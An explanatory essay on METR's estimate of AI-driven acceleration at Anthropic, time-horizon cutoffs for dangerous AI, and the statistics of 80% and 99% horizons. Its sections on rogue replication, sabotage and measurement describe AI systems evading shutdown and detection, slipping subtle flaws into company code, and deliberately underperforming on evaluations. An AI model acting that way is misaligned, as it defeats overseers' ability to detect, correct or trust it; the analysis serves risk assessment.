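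The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many tests into one number. Since October 2025, the company's models have gained points on it 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Anthropic's threshold is two, so here too, whether the speedup meets the threshold depends on whether one uses the point estimate or the upper end of the interval.

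The result also depends on how the comparison is set up. It ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 across METR's alternative analyses and fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR suggests that the lower figure may arise because Anthropic's earlier scores understated its models, making the recent rise look too steep, or because its models are less tuned to the tests than those of its competitors. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's estimate is higher than the 1.7 Anthropic published with its Haiku 5.5 model because METR included unreleased Anthropic models, whose data outsiders cannot see.

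METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up, though it thinks other causes probably played a large part in late 2025. METR says it might be overestimating the acceleration, for example because the index focuses on tasks that are easy to check, or if Anthropic's earlier progress was unusually slow. It might also be underestimating the acceleration, because some growth rates seem to have risen again recently. It found no convincing sign of a bottleneck that would stop progress within a year, but its view on this changed several times during the work.

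Readers can check little of this. METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR says the public must therefore rely on its judgement more than it considers ideal.

Anthropic largely accepted METR's findings. Sam McCandlish, the co-founder responsible for the scaling policy, wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, although it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up the research. In his statement, reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he accepted that the cuts made METR's work harder to verify. But he argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster, which would increase the risks that worried METR.

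Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher, compared her colleagues' report with the policy and thought Anthropic appeared to have already crossed its threshold, as thezvi reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. On 10 November, Anthropic stated in a filing for its stock market listing that it had met the threshold. It said it based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, rather than on what it had observed in current ones. A day earlier, it had written that Claude Mythos 5.2 did not meet the threshold, though it was uncertain about this. The two statements are compatible because the earlier one concerns a single model and the later one concerns the direction of the company's research.

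The consequences of meeting the threshold are less clear. Zinner lists the policy's plans, which include recording critical development work and using AI to look for suspicious behaviour by staff and AI systems. In the filing, Anthropic says only that it is evaluating the implications. On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would delay the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks. It would also wait 14 days before using any new frontier model for research to make later models more capable. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that no outsider saw the original schedule or can check the new one, and that in October the company had already disclosed a delay of more than a month. If so, at least part of the delay cannot be a response to the November determination.

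### Measuring the effect instead of the horizon

Measuring a model's effect on the pace of research avoids several problems with time horizons. Evaluators don't have to build month-long tasks, pay people to complete them, or guess how success on tidy test problems carries over to a company's real work. They also don't have to choose a success rate, because the pace of research already reflects the effort spent fixing the model's failures.

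It also captures acceleration that a horizon cutoff would miss. Anthropic's staff told METR that AI was speeding up their research mainly by assisting people, with little work done fully autonomously. A company could therefore make two years of progress in one year with models that cannot finish a month-long project alone. For anyone worried that AI capabilities will advance faster than precautions, the pace of progress matters more than whether a model can work without help.

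But the same property makes the measure a poor test of autonomy. A model can meet the threshold while people still direct the research, so meeting it is little evidence of what the model could do without them. A stolen copy might be able to hire servers, earn money and evade shutdown whether or not it had sped up research. The pace of progress at Anthropic doesn't measure a model's capacity for rogue replication, so a developer that stops using time horizons needs another test for that threat.

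A measure of AI's effect on the pace of progress also gives its result late, because a change in pace becomes visible only after the faster research has produced several models. By contrast, METR tested GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in about two weeks, around the time of its release, and could project the result forward. Anthropic warned investors in its October filing that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards, and a week later it added that this had already happened. Letting an expected acceleration meet the threshold is a sensible response, but the decision then depends on forecasts. Anthropic kept its forecasts for future models, among other material, out of METR's public report, and the filing does not specify which models the company has in mind or how much acceleration it expects from them.

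Anthropic has moved away from time horizons but still relies on benchmarks. The figure of 1.9 comes from an index of test scores, and the tests favour problems with answers that are easy to check. If models improve much faster on such problems than at choosing what to study, the index will exaggerate the gain in research. The index also requires a baseline period, which a single model's time horizon does not. The choice of which past years count as normal affects how soon Anthropic meets its threshold, and few people outside the company can see enough of the data to challenge that choice.

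## Would a day, a week, a month or a year of work be dangerous?

METR judged in 2025 that a 20-hour horizon was too short for AI R&D automation or rogue replication, but it did not say what length would be enough. Others have suggested a week, a month or a year. They disagree mainly about whether a dangerous AI system would have to carry out a whole harmful project as a single task, or only the longest part that cannot be split into smaller tasks.

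### The case for a work-year

The longest of these cutoffs comes from *How large of a breakthrough is necessary for dangerous AI?*, a 2025 post on the online forum LessWrong. Its author defines a catastrophe as killing at least 100 million people, and considers only those that AI systems cause by acting on their own. Causing one would probably take decades or even centuries of skilled human labour. The author takes one work-year as a lower bound and concludes that an AI system would need a horizon of at least 2,000 hours.

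The best models then had 50% horizons of about two hours, a thousandth of that length. The author put the chance of closing the gap within six months at about 3%, because it would take roughly five advances as large as the transformer, the design behind today's language models. By spring 2026, Claude Mythos Preview had a horizon of at least 16 hours, which narrowed the gap to a factor of 125 at most, or about seven doublings.

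One work-year is a cautious lower bound on the labour, but it does not set a lower bound on the horizon. Two thousand hours of work could be one 2,000-hour task or 2,000 one-hour tasks, and only the single long task requires a 2,000-hour horizon.

The author also thought that the most likely way for AI to reach work-year tasks quickly was a coding breakthrough that automated AI research, which would then produce the other advances. But automated AI research is one of the dangers a cutoff is meant to warn of. If progress took that route, AI would reach a cutoff of 2,000 hours, or one work-year, only after that danger had arrived.

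In a footnote, the author concedes that matching time horizons to dangerous levels of ability may be fundamentally flawed. Mastering week-long tasks might also suddenly enable a system to do year-long ones. A system that had just reached 40 hours would then be close to the cutoff, even though its time horizon still appeared 50 times too short. A commenter on *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, METR's forum announcement of the metric, asks readers to imagine AI systems that almost never fail at tasks that take people ten years, yet can't do tasks that take 160 years. That seems absurd, which suggests that beyond some length, longer tasks add little difficulty. The example doesn't show whether that length is ten years or one week.

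### The longest part of a project

A commenter on *How large of a breakthrough is necessary for dangerous AI?* objected that AI systems can already do some things that take people more than a year, such as writing a billion words of fiction. At 1,000 words an hour, that would take one person 500 work-years, but no single task has to be long because the stories can be short and separate. The commenter argued that the relevant measure is a project's irreducible task length, meaning the hardest or longest bottleneck within it.

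The commenter agreed that a catastrophe would take more than a year of labour, but doubted that any part of it had an irreducible length of a year, or that any task does. The commenter found it plausible that the first systems with reliable one-month horizons would be no more limited by task length than humans are, and thought the same was unlikely but possible at one week. "Reliable" implies a success rate well above 50%, so neither guess is a cutoff for the 50% horizon. The commenter said the claim was more about true ability than about METR's measurements, but found it fairly plausible for well-scoped AI research tasks too.

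The difference can be written down simply. If the indivisible parts of a project take t₁, t₂, …, tₙ hours, then

total labour = t₁ + t₂ + … + tₙ

irreducible task length = the largest of t₁, t₂, …, tₙ

The table applies this to three invented projects, each of which would take one person 2,000 hours.

| Project | Time for one person | Time for a large team | Irreducible task length |
|---|---|---|---|
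| Fifty 40-hour parts in any order | 2,000 h | 40 h | 40 h |
| Fifty 40-hour parts, each building on the last | 2,000 h | 2,000 h | 40 h |
| A 400-hour plan that one person must make, then forty 40-hour parts in any order | 2,000 h | 440 h | 400 h |

A team can't speed up the project in the middle row, because each part can't start until the one before it is finished. But a new person could take over every week if the previous person left good notes, so nobody would need to work on it for longer than 40 hours. The project in the bottom row needs someone who can keep track of a single problem for ten work-weeks.

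A system with a 50% horizon of 40 hours and a slope of b = 0.6 would have a 50% chance of completing each 40-hour part but only a 12% chance of producing the 400-hour plan. If it could recognise its failures and try again, and if each attempt were independent, it would finish fifty 40-hour parts in about 100 attempts.

This is too optimistic, because repeated attempts are not independent. GPT-5 failed every attempt at about a third of the tasks close to its horizon in length. If the same share held here, about 17 of the fifty parts would stop the system however often it tried, unless it found a way around them. A 50% horizon as long as the longest part is therefore unlikely to be enough for the whole project.

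The commenter's example of a catastrophe was a wave of coordinated cyberattacks on critical infrastructure around the world. More targets would mean more labour, but the longest part need not grow with the number of targets. The commenter listed four main obstacles for the AI systems of 2025:

- programming skill
- making a passable plan and following it without blundering into failure
- getting enough computing power that nobody monitors
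- alignment, meaning whether the system would pursue such a goal at all

The commenter expected task length to matter most for making and following the plan. A system able to carry out the attack might still fail often at one-day AI research tasks, which would put the danger below a work-day cutoff. The commenter thought the scenario very unlikely in the near term, and this is an untested guess. But it's a reason not to treat a horizon under a week as proof of safety.

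### What resists splitting

How much a long horizon matters depends on how far people or AI systems can divide the work. Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026), an essay by a METR researcher, argues that human work becomes easier to divide as it gets longer. A programmer can't usefully share an hour's work on one failing software test, because each step depends on what they have just seen. One person working alone is probably fastest on an eight-hour project, such as a simple browser game, because the parts keep affecting one another. Month-long projects often benefit from a written design and separate assignments, and projects of several work-years nearly always need them.

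On this view, a typical large software project is a collection of tasks that take a few weeks each. If that were completely true, systems that could consistently do 80-hour tasks could make steady progress on projects of any size. Some copies would plan and hand out the work, and others would do it. The author expects this probably won't fully work, but might work surprisingly well for many software projects.

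One obstacle to splitting a long project into short tasks is keeping the plan coherent. The essay guesses that dividing a six-month project so cleanly that nobody needs to understand the whole might itself take two months. The project would take about 1,000 hours, and the longest part that can't be split would still take about 330. If planning also took a third of a work-year project, the longest part would be about 670 hours, or four work-months. Splitting would then lower the necessary horizon by only a factor of three, compared with fifty for the hypothetical project with fifty equal parts.

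Combining the results is also hard to delegate, because parts that work separately can fail together. A commenter on *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, a 2026 forum post about software engineering (SWE), imagines a huge team of people who know little about the project. The team could rebuild an existing program by fixing one failed test at a time, but the commenter would expect the code to be hard to maintain and to contain many mistakes in anything the tests didn't cover. The commenter sees roughly this pattern in programs that AI systems have rebuilt. Finding such faults takes someone who understands how the whole program should behave.

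Surprises cause a different problem, because they can show that the original division of the work was wrong. A commenter on Richard Ngo's *Clarifying and predicting AGI* (2023) describes spending a month or two on the early design of an unusual lidar, an instrument that measures distance with laser light. By the end, the commenter could immediately list the consequences of a proposed change, even a new one. A replacement could have read the conclusions in notes, but would still have had to build up much of that understanding. Summarising a 10,000-page book might also take a person a month, the commenter notes, but it is much easier to divide, so two tasks of the same length can require very different horizons.

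AI systems may lose less context than people do when they hand work over. *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* notes that they are extremely good at absorbing a complicated situation from clear written notes, and Planned Obsolescence expects them to keep far more records than human teams would. Estimates based on human experience could therefore overstate the time horizon an AI would need to be dangerous. This advantage depends on how much of what the next system needs can be written down, so it is smallest when success relies on judgement that nobody has put into words.

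### Why METR chose a work-month

Kwa and colleagues (2025) used one work-month as the reference level for their forecasts. They wanted a level at which AI systems might both produce large economic value on their own and be capable of catastrophic actions.

One of their two reasons comes from Ngo's scale of "t-AGI", which treats artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a matter of degree rather than something a system either has or lacks. To count as a t-AGI, a system has to outperform the majority of experts at most kinds of mental work when those experts have only time t for each task. The system itself can take any amount of time. Ngo gives examples for each level, and the table shows those for the four longest times.

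| Time for the human experts | Examples of tasks |
|---|---|
| 1 hour | short articles, online errands, most tasks in office jobs |
| 1 day | negotiating business deals, developing new apps, running experiments |
| 1 month | founding a startup, supervising large projects, making scientific discoveries |
| 1 year | basically everything |

Kwa and colleagues infer that a 1-month AGI would outdo humans at valuable work such as writing large applications, founding companies and making discoveries. But a 1-month AGI is much more capable than a system with a one-month 50% horizon on METR's tasks. The AGI has to beat most experts at most kinds of thinking, while the other system only has to pass half of the software tasks of that length. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that their forecasts cover only software and research tasks, though they think a system with a one-month horizon may well be capable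 in other areas too.

Kwa and colleagues' other reason for using a month is that new employees begin to produce value after about that long. A system with a one-month horizon might likewise learn how a company works and then do jobs that depend on that knowledge. Such knowledge matters because insiders can be many times faster than newcomers, as METR found with its own software. A month is a rough figure, though, because a source they cite puts onboarding at anywhere from a few weeks to more than a year.

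Both reasons concern usefulness more than danger. Kwa and colleagues say only that they "cannot rule out" catastrophic ability in a system that does month-long tasks half the time. That makes a month a reasonable level to watch, but it doesn't show that a system limited to week-long tasks would be safe. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* partly supports choosing a month, because it says most jobs need little planning or execution beyond that. It also warns that METR's tidy tasks leave out most of what makes such jobs hard.

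There is already some evidence that a one-month horizon in a narrow area is not enough to be dangerous. *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* tentatively estimates that by March 2026 public models had reached 50% horizons of between a month and several years on large software tasks that are easy and cheap to check and need few new ideas. No catastrophe followed. A commenter replied that the real horizon on these tasks might be only a few days or a week, because they are so easy to divide. If so, the models had not reached a one-month horizon, and measuring the tasks by the time one person would need greatly overstated what the models could do.

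### What a horizon of months would measure

In METR's January 2026 note, Thomas Kwa calls it "fraught" to speculate about the effects of a horizon of months or years. One reason is that most human work of that length involves collaboration, which METR's tasks don't. He also points out that nobody has precisely defined which population of tasks the suite represents, so reasonable people could extend it to longer tasks in different ways. For example, a suite of month-long tasks could consist mostly of rebuilding programs or mostly of designing new instruments. The same model might have a horizon of months on the programs, which are easily divided into parts, and of days on the instruments.

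Planned Obsolescence reports that another METR researcher proposed measuring tasks by the calendar time a large team would need, rather than the time one person would need. The two are close for tasks in METR's suite, which take up to about a day, but they can diverge quickly for longer projects. For example, a project with fifty parts that can be done in any order takes one person a work-year but a team one work-week.

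The other suggestion comes from the discussion under *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*. It measures a task by how many hours each person would need to work on it for an unlimited supply of people to finish it. A system with a one-week horizon then has a 50% chance of matching a team whose members each leave after a week. The post's author would cap the team's total labour at about 100 times what the task normally needs. This measure comes closest to irreducible task length. It gives 40 hours for the project in which each part builds on the last, while team time gives 2,000.

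The meaning of a one-week cutoff depends on how the horizon is defined. According to the post's author, a system with a one-week horizon under the replaceable-workers definition could speed up AI research a lot, while a one-week horizon at a 50% success rate on METR's definition would matter much less. The author adds that the replaceable-workers definition might make real effects harder to predict, because one would also have to know how much divided work can achieve. A cutoff of weeks or months is therefore unclear unless it specifies whether it refers to one person's time, a team's time or the longest indivisible part of the work.

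### AI R&D automation

A work-day on METR's software tasks looks too short for AI R&D automation, as METR argued when it set its 20-hour bound. But a commenter under Ngo's post predicted that systems would automate large parts of AI research once they could do nearly all relevant intellectual tasks that take people 2,000 seconds (about 33 minutes). The faster research would then soon extend their abilities to longer tasks. METR's results don't test this prediction, because the best models can do software tasks that take people more than half an hour but still do poorly on many tasks that need judgement. The prediction suggests that the range of tasks a system can do may matter as much as their length.

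AI systems might take over much of the engineering once they can consistently do tasks of a work-week or two, such as the 80-hour tasks in Planned Obsolescence's argument. But research also requires judgement in choosing ideas and interpreting results. *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* says that machine learning research at AI companies usually needs either expensive tests or a good deal of this judgement, which is improving much more slowly in models than their general ability to act on their own. It argues that fast engineers with mediocre judgement could still speed up research considerably if people supplied the ideas. Reaching METR's threshold of a tenfold speed-up would take more than that.

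A work-month is a more plausible level for nearly complete automation, if the horizon covers research judgement as well as code. Ngo places scientific discovery at this level. None of these writers identifies a part of AI research that takes a work-year of undivided effort. The nearest example in Planned Obsolescence is a mathematician who struggles with one hard conjecture for a year, and the essay says only that this might be a genuine year-long task. A work-year cutoff would therefore probably be too late for this danger.

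### Rogue replication

No source gives a task length for rogue replication. The work-year argument doesn't help, because the total work needed to survive grows for as long as the system runs, though much of it may consist of short tasks such as paying for servers or moving to new ones. Ngo's examples suggest a rough range, with online errands at the one-hour level, negotiating deals at one day, and founding a company at one month. The one-month level could be too high, because a rogue system might not need to build a lasting company.

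Whether someone is trying to stop an AI system may matter more than the length of the task. In 2023, Ngo thought it more likely than not that by the end of 2025 AI systems would pass the autonomous replication tests used in 2023. But he didn't expect them to be able to escape from secure servers, or to avoid detection if cloud providers tried to find them. The tests and a real escape could involve tasks of similar length, but in a real escape someone would be trying to stop the system. A mistake might expose it, and it couldn't try again as it could after writing a program that failed.

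A day-long task horizon might be enough for an AI system to replicate itself if nobody is looking for it, but a month-long horizon might not be enough against a determined search. It may be sensible to test for replication directly when a system's horizon reaches a week or a month, since neither length can show whether the system has that ability.

### Sabotage

The sources give no task length for sabotage either. METR thought a convincing assessment might require working much more closely with the developer. A single act of sabotage could be very short. A system that writes code for an AI company could add a subtle flaw during an ordinary task, so even a work-day may be too high a cutoff. A campaign lasting months would be harder, because the system would have to pursue the same hidden aim through many separate jobs. It might have no memory from one job to the next, and the people checking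 its work would have many chances to notice a pattern.

How much damage an act does depends on what the system can access. OpenAI gave METR unverified assurances that it did not use GPT-5.1-Codex-Max for critical safety or evaluation work, and that people oversaw any security-critical task the model performed. Such restrictions could limit sabotage at any task length, whereas a time-horizon cutoff would not prevent a short act of sabotage in a critical place.

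AI systems could also sabotage the measurement. *How large of a breakthrough is necessary for dangerous AI?* suggests that beyond some level of ability, they might learn to get around oversight and appear less capable than they are. The post does not give the horizon at which this would begin. A developer that waited for a measured horizon of one week before tightening its controls would be relying on a test that such a model could deliberately fail.

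## How much shorter is the horizon at higher success rates?

Raising the required success rate from 50% to 80% usually shortens a model's horizon by a factor of four to six, and sometimes by more. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR's estimate falls from 2 hours 42 minutes to about 30 minutes, a factor of 5.4. For Claude Opus 4.5, it falls from 4 hours 49 minutes to 27 minutes, a factor of 10.7. Opus 4.5 therefore has a slightly shorter 80% horizon than GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, despite its much longer 50% horizon. The factor is about four for the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet and at least five for Claude Mythos Preview.

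METR publishes no 99% horizons, so anyone who wants a cutoff for near-certain success has to calculate one from the figures for lower success rates. The calculation requires an assumption about how the success rate falls as tasks get longer. Researchers have used three curves for this, and the 99% horizons calculated from them differ by a factor of six.

### A constant chance of failure

The simplest curve comes from Toby Ord, a researcher at the University of Oxford. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an AI agent is equally likely to fail in each minute of a task, counting in minutes of human working time. The chance of failing in the next minute, given no failure so far, is called the hazard rate. If it is constant, success decays exponentially, like a radioactive substance, and the 50% horizon is the agent's half-life:

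p = 0.5^(t / h₅₀)

Here p is the chance of success on a task of length t, and h₅₀ is the 50% horizon. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of finishing a one-day task has a 25% chance of finishing a two-day task.

Solving for the length at which the agent succeeds with probability p gives

h₅₀ / hₚ = ln 0.5 / ln p

If a system is equally likely to fail in each minute of a task, its 50% horizon is 3.1 times its 80% horizon (0.693 / 0.223) and 69 times its 99% horizon (0.693 / 0.01005). A system with a 50% horizon of 69 hours would then have a 99% horizon of one hour.

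Ord explains this by treating a long task as a series of smaller ones, all of which the agent must complete. The total risk doesn't depend on how the task is divided, so one 60-minute task carries the same risk as six 10-minute tasks in a row. If this is right, agents are poor at recovering from mistakes, because failing any one subtask ruins the whole attempt.

The evidence for the constant-hazard model was fairly thin. Ord drew exponential curves over METR's charts and judged that they fitted about as well as METR's logistic curves, with one adjustable number per agent instead of two. He did no formal comparison and called the results only suggestive. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, the model predicts an 80% horizon of 52 minutes. METR's 95% interval was 9 to 80 minutes, so that measurement alone can't rule the model out. But for all four agents above, the measured ratio of the 50% horizon to the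 80% horizon is larger than the 3.1 the model predicts, which suggests that assuming a constant hazard rate overstates agents' reliability on short tasks.

### Two curves with more failures on short tasks

METR's logistic curve has a second adjustable number, its slope, so it can match a larger gap. METR's March 2026 post on modelling assumptions gives a formula for any success rate, which can be rearranged as

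h₅₀ / hₚ = (p / (1 − p))^(1/β)

The expression in the first bracket is the odds of success, and β is the slope. At 80% the odds are 4 to 1. If the 80% horizon is five times shorter than the 50% horizon, then 4^(1/β) = 5, so the exponent 1/β is ln 5 / ln 4, or 1.161. (This slope is equivalent to b = 0.6 in the earlier examples.) At 99% the odds are 99 to 1, and 99^1.161 is about 207, so the 99% horizon is about 200 times shorter than the 50% horizon.

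The Weibull curve, which engineers and medical researchers use to describe lifetimes, adds a different number to Ord's model:

p = 0.5^((t / h₅₀)^k)

The shape parameter k sets how the hazard rate changes. If k is 1, the hazard rate is constant and the formula is the same as Ord's. If k is below 1, the hazard rate falls as the task goes on, and if k is above 1, it rises. The gap between success rates becomes

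h₅₀ / hₚ = (ln 0.5 / ln p)^(1/k)

This is Ord's ratio raised to the power 1/k. With k = 0.7, the power is 1.43, so the ratio rises from 3.1 to 5.0 at an 80% success rate and from 69 to about 420 at 99%.

The table applies all three curves to a system with a 50% horizon of 16 hours. The number in brackets shows how many times shorter than 16 hours each horizon is.

| Success rate | Constant hazard rate | Logistic, fivefold gap | Weibull, k = 0.7 |
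|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 5 h 9 min (3.1) | 3 h 12 min (5.0) | 3 h 10 min (5.0) |
| 90% | 2 h 26 min (6.6) | 1 h 15 min (13) | 1 h 5 min (15) |
| 99% | 14 min (69) | 4 min 38 s (207) | 2 min 16 s (423) |
| 99.9% | 83 s (693) | 19 s (about 3,000) | 5 s (about 11,400) |

A system that can do two days' work with a 50% success rate can do somewhere between 2 and 14 minutes of work with a 99% success rate.

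The logistic and Weibull columns are almost identical at 80% but differ by a factor of two at 99%, because the failure rate falls more slowly on the Weibull curve as tasks get shorter. With a constant hazard rate, cutting a small failure rate to a tenth, say from 1% to 0.1%, requires tasks 10 times shorter. The same cut requires tasks about 14 times shorter on the logistic curve and about 27 times shorter on the Weibull curve, so each further tenfold cut roughly doubles the ratio between their horizons.

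The order of the curves changes for tasks longer than the 50% horizon. On a task of one work-month, the same 16-hour system would succeed 12% of the time on the logistic curve, 3% on the Weibull curve and 0.07% with a constant hazard rate. The choice of curve therefore affects cutoffs for long tasks with low success rates as well as cutoffs near certainty, and a curve that predicts less success than the others in one range can predict more in the other.

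The conversions are also very sensitive to their inputs. Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. On the logistic curve, a fourfold gap makes the 99% horizon 99 times shorter than the 50% horizon, and a sixfold gap makes it 380 times shorter. For the two models at the start of this section, the logistic conversion gives 99% horizons of 36 seconds for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and 7 seconds for Claude Opus 4.5. The conversion probably magnified small errors in the measured gap, since it's hard to believe that Claude Opus 4.5 was five times worse at reliable work.

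### Does the risk of failure fall during a task?

The case for the Weibull curve comes from Hamilton (2026), who fitted it to METR's results and found a shape parameter below 1 for every model. The parameter was mostly between 0.6 and 0.9 for the leading models and about 0.37 for the people METR timed. Hamilton took this to mean that agents become less likely to fail as they get further into a task, and that this effect is much stronger in people. A person who understands a task well enough to get through the first few minutes rarely fails later.

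More capable models had lower hazard rates overall, but a model's capability was not clearly linked to its shape parameter. If that holds, future models will have longer horizons at every success rate while the ratio between their 50% and 99% horizons stays the same. Hamilton warns against drawing strong conclusions from this, because the weaker models failed so early that the estimates for them are unreliable.

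The analysis persuaded Ord to stop assuming a constant hazard rate. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), he credits the finding that the shape parameter was significantly below 1 for every model. Better fit alone would not have convinced him, since a more flexible curve will always fit better. He puts the parameter's typical value at about 0.6, which would make the 99% horizon about 1,160 times shorter than the 50% horizon, or 50 seconds for the 16-hour system. At 0.9, the top of Hamilton's range, it would be 110 times shorter, or nearly 9 minutes.

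This is good evidence against using one exponential curve for a whole task suite, but much weaker evidence for choosing the Weibull curve over the logistic one. Hamilton compared the two on 14 language models, and each fitted better on seven. A combined analysis slightly favoured the logistic curve. The curves nearly coincide at middling success rates, where most of the data are, and Hamilton estimates that telling them apart at very high success rates would take more than 10,000 tasks. Ord slightly prefers the Weibull curve because he finds it more plausible before considering the data, but he concludes that 99% horizons are "deeply uncertain".

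He also says the Weibull curve puts the 99% horizon at a twentieth of the logistic value, but in the table above it is about half. If the two curves agreed at both 50% and 80%, they could differ by a factor of 20 at 99% only if the 80% horizon were more than a thousand times shorter than the 50% horizon. His figure therefore probably comes from fitted curves that already disagree at 80%, so it overstates the gap at 99% for anyone with a reliable 80% measurement.

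A more basic objection to reading the shape parameter as a fact about how agents work is that METR's results show how often agents succeed at tasks of different lengths, not how the risk of failure changes within one task. Suppose an agent has a constant hazard rate on every task, but half the tasks at each length are hard, with a half-life of 1 hour, and half are easy, with a half-life of 10 hours. It would succeed on 72% of 1-hour tasks and 25% of 10-hour tasks. A single constant hazard rate that gave 72% at 1 hour would give less than 4% at 10 hours. The hazard rate seems to fall, but only because nearly all the successes on long tasks come from the easy half.

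Ord had raised this possibility in a footnote to his first paper. In *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, Zhao (2026) proved that any logistic curve on which the 80% horizon is at most a quarter of the 50% horizon could come from tasks that each have a constant hazard rate, or from tasks on which the hazard rate rises. In all the pairs at the start of this section, the 50% horizon is about four or more times the 80% horizon, so they can't show whether the hazard rate falls, stays constant or rises within a task. When Zhao simulated agents with constant hazard rates on tasks of mixed difficulty, the Weibull fit gave a shape of 0.53, which on Hamilton's reading would have meant a steeply falling hazard rate.

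Zhao used repeated attempts to get more out of the data. If the hazard rate is constant, succeeding twice at a task is as likely as succeeding once at a task twice as long, because the agent has to go the same number of minutes without failing. A curve showing how often two attempts both succeed should then be the ordinary success curve shifted one doubling of task length toward shorter tasks. The shift should be larger if the hazard rate falls during a task and smaller if it rises.

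No model's 95% interval was entirely above one doubling, so the repeated attempts give no sign of a falling hazard rate. The five strongest models in METR's older data had intervals entirely below one, which points to a rising hazard rate. The newer data are less clear, because nine of the ten strongest models had intervals entirely below one in the main analysis, but none did when Zhao used only tasks that METR had timed people doing.

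The method assumes that attempts are independent and that a two-hour task is like a one-hour task continued for longer. METR never runs the same task at two lengths, so nobody can check the second assumption with its data. A shift of less than one doubling could also mean that a task's difficulty for AI systems rises faster than the time it takes people. Zhao discloses that AI assistants did much of the mathematics and coding, though the central argument is short and easy to follow. The sensible conclusion is that Hamilton's shape parameter describes METR's mixture of tasks, and that nobody yet knows whether an agent becomes more or less likely to fail as it works.

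This doesn't affect the conversion table, which depends only on the overall success curve, but it does affect whether splitting a long project into short pieces helps. If most of the risk comes early in every piece of work, a project of fifty pieces has fifty risky beginnings, and one long run might be more likely to succeed. If errors build up instead, frequent fresh starts would help. Hamilton's results by themselves don't support either conclusion.

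### What the 80% horizon adds

METR reads the 80% horizon off the same fitted curve as the 50% horizon rather than measuring it separately. The curve has only two parameters, so results at one end shift the whole curve. In METR's January 2026 note, Kwa points out that improvement on tasks a model completes only 20% of the time can shorten its 80% horizon. He calls the 80% figure an afterthought, intended as a robustness check.

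Alexander Barry showed the reverse effect in METR's post on modelling assumptions. He took the results for Claude Opus 4.6 and changed every failure on tasks under 15 minutes into a success. This hypothetical model is strictly better than the real one, yet its 50% horizon was 9 hours instead of 12. Its 80% horizon nearly doubled, to more than 2 hours. The logistic curve predicts almost no failures on very easy tasks, so a few failures there flatten the fitted curve, which raises the 50% horizon and lowers the 80% horizon.

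The method therefore produces part of the gap between the two horizons. Barry tried about ten other reasonable ways of fitting the data. For recent models, some of them raised the 80% horizon by up to 100% and lowered the 50% horizon by up to 35%. Errors in the human times also widen the gap. Barry roughly guesses that correcting for them should raise 80% horizons by about 20%, though he could not rule out anything from no change to a 50% increase. The published gap for Claude Opus 4.6 was about tenfold. After he adjusted for these errors, it was between fivefold and sixfold on each of the four curves for which the adjustment worked.

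The best predictor in Barry's comparison was a logistic curve with the same slope for every model. Nguyen and Fithian likewise found that a shared slope beat METR's separate slopes on 11 of their 12 measures. If all models share a slope, the 80% horizon is the same fraction of the 50% horizon for each of them, so it adds no information about a particular model. METR's 50% horizon is 5.4 times the 80% horizon for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and 10.7 times for Claude Opus 4.5, but that difference would then be mostly noise. That seems the best reading for now, and it makes a fivefold gap a better default than the gap METR measured for the newest model.

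The 80% horizon also depends on which tasks the success rate is averaged over. Zhao describes an analysis in which the horizon changed by about a factor of ten between two definitions. One uses tasks of average difficulty for their length. The other uses tasks drawn at random from all those of a given length, and it gives a shorter horizon because some of them are far harder than average. The second definition is the better guide for someone who gives an AI system whatever work comes up.

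As GPT-5's results suggested, most of the shortfall seems to come from particular tasks that a model can't do, rather than from random slips. Zhao cites a measurement of the task length at which a model succeeds four times in a row on half of the tasks. This horizon was 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter than the ordinary 50% horizon. If all tasks of a given length were equally hard and attempts were independent, a 50% chance of four straight successes would require an 84% chance on each attempt. On a logistic curve with a fivefold gap between the 50% and 80% horizons, that would make the horizon nearly seven times shorter. A model with an 80% horizon of three hours therefore seems more likely to fail consistently at certain three-hour tasks than to fail at every kind one time in five.

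### Why nobody can measure a 99% horizon

Kwa and colleagues said that their data could not support confident horizon estimates even at a 95% success rate. That weakens Marcus's suggestion that METR's suite still has plenty of room to track progress at that level, because even if the tasks are hard enough, there are too few of them.

Kwa estimates in METR's January 2026 note that measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 highly diverse tasks in each band of task lengths. A system that succeeds 99% of the time would fail about three of those 300, barely enough to distinguish it from one that fails six or seven. The TH1.1 suite has only 228 tasks across all lengths. According to *How to game the METR plot*, the original suite had only six tasks that take people between two and four hours. A system with a true success rate of 99% would pass all six 94% of the time, but one with a true success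 rate of 90% would also pass all six more than half the time.

Running the same six tasks more often wouldn't fix this, because the failures that matter at a 99% success rate come from unusual tasks. If the suite leaves out the kind of task that a system fails at in real use, the system will look safer than it is.

The tasks would also have to be nearly perfect, with far fewer than 1% broken, unfair or wrongly marked, according to Kwa. If 2% were defective, even a flawless system would score 98%, and METR would estimate every model's 99% horizon as zero. METR's suites don't meet that standard. The seven faulty tasks it found when testing GPT-5.1-Codex-Max made up 4% of the suite. That rate is tolerable for a 50% horizon, but at 99% the defects would outnumber the real failures four to one.

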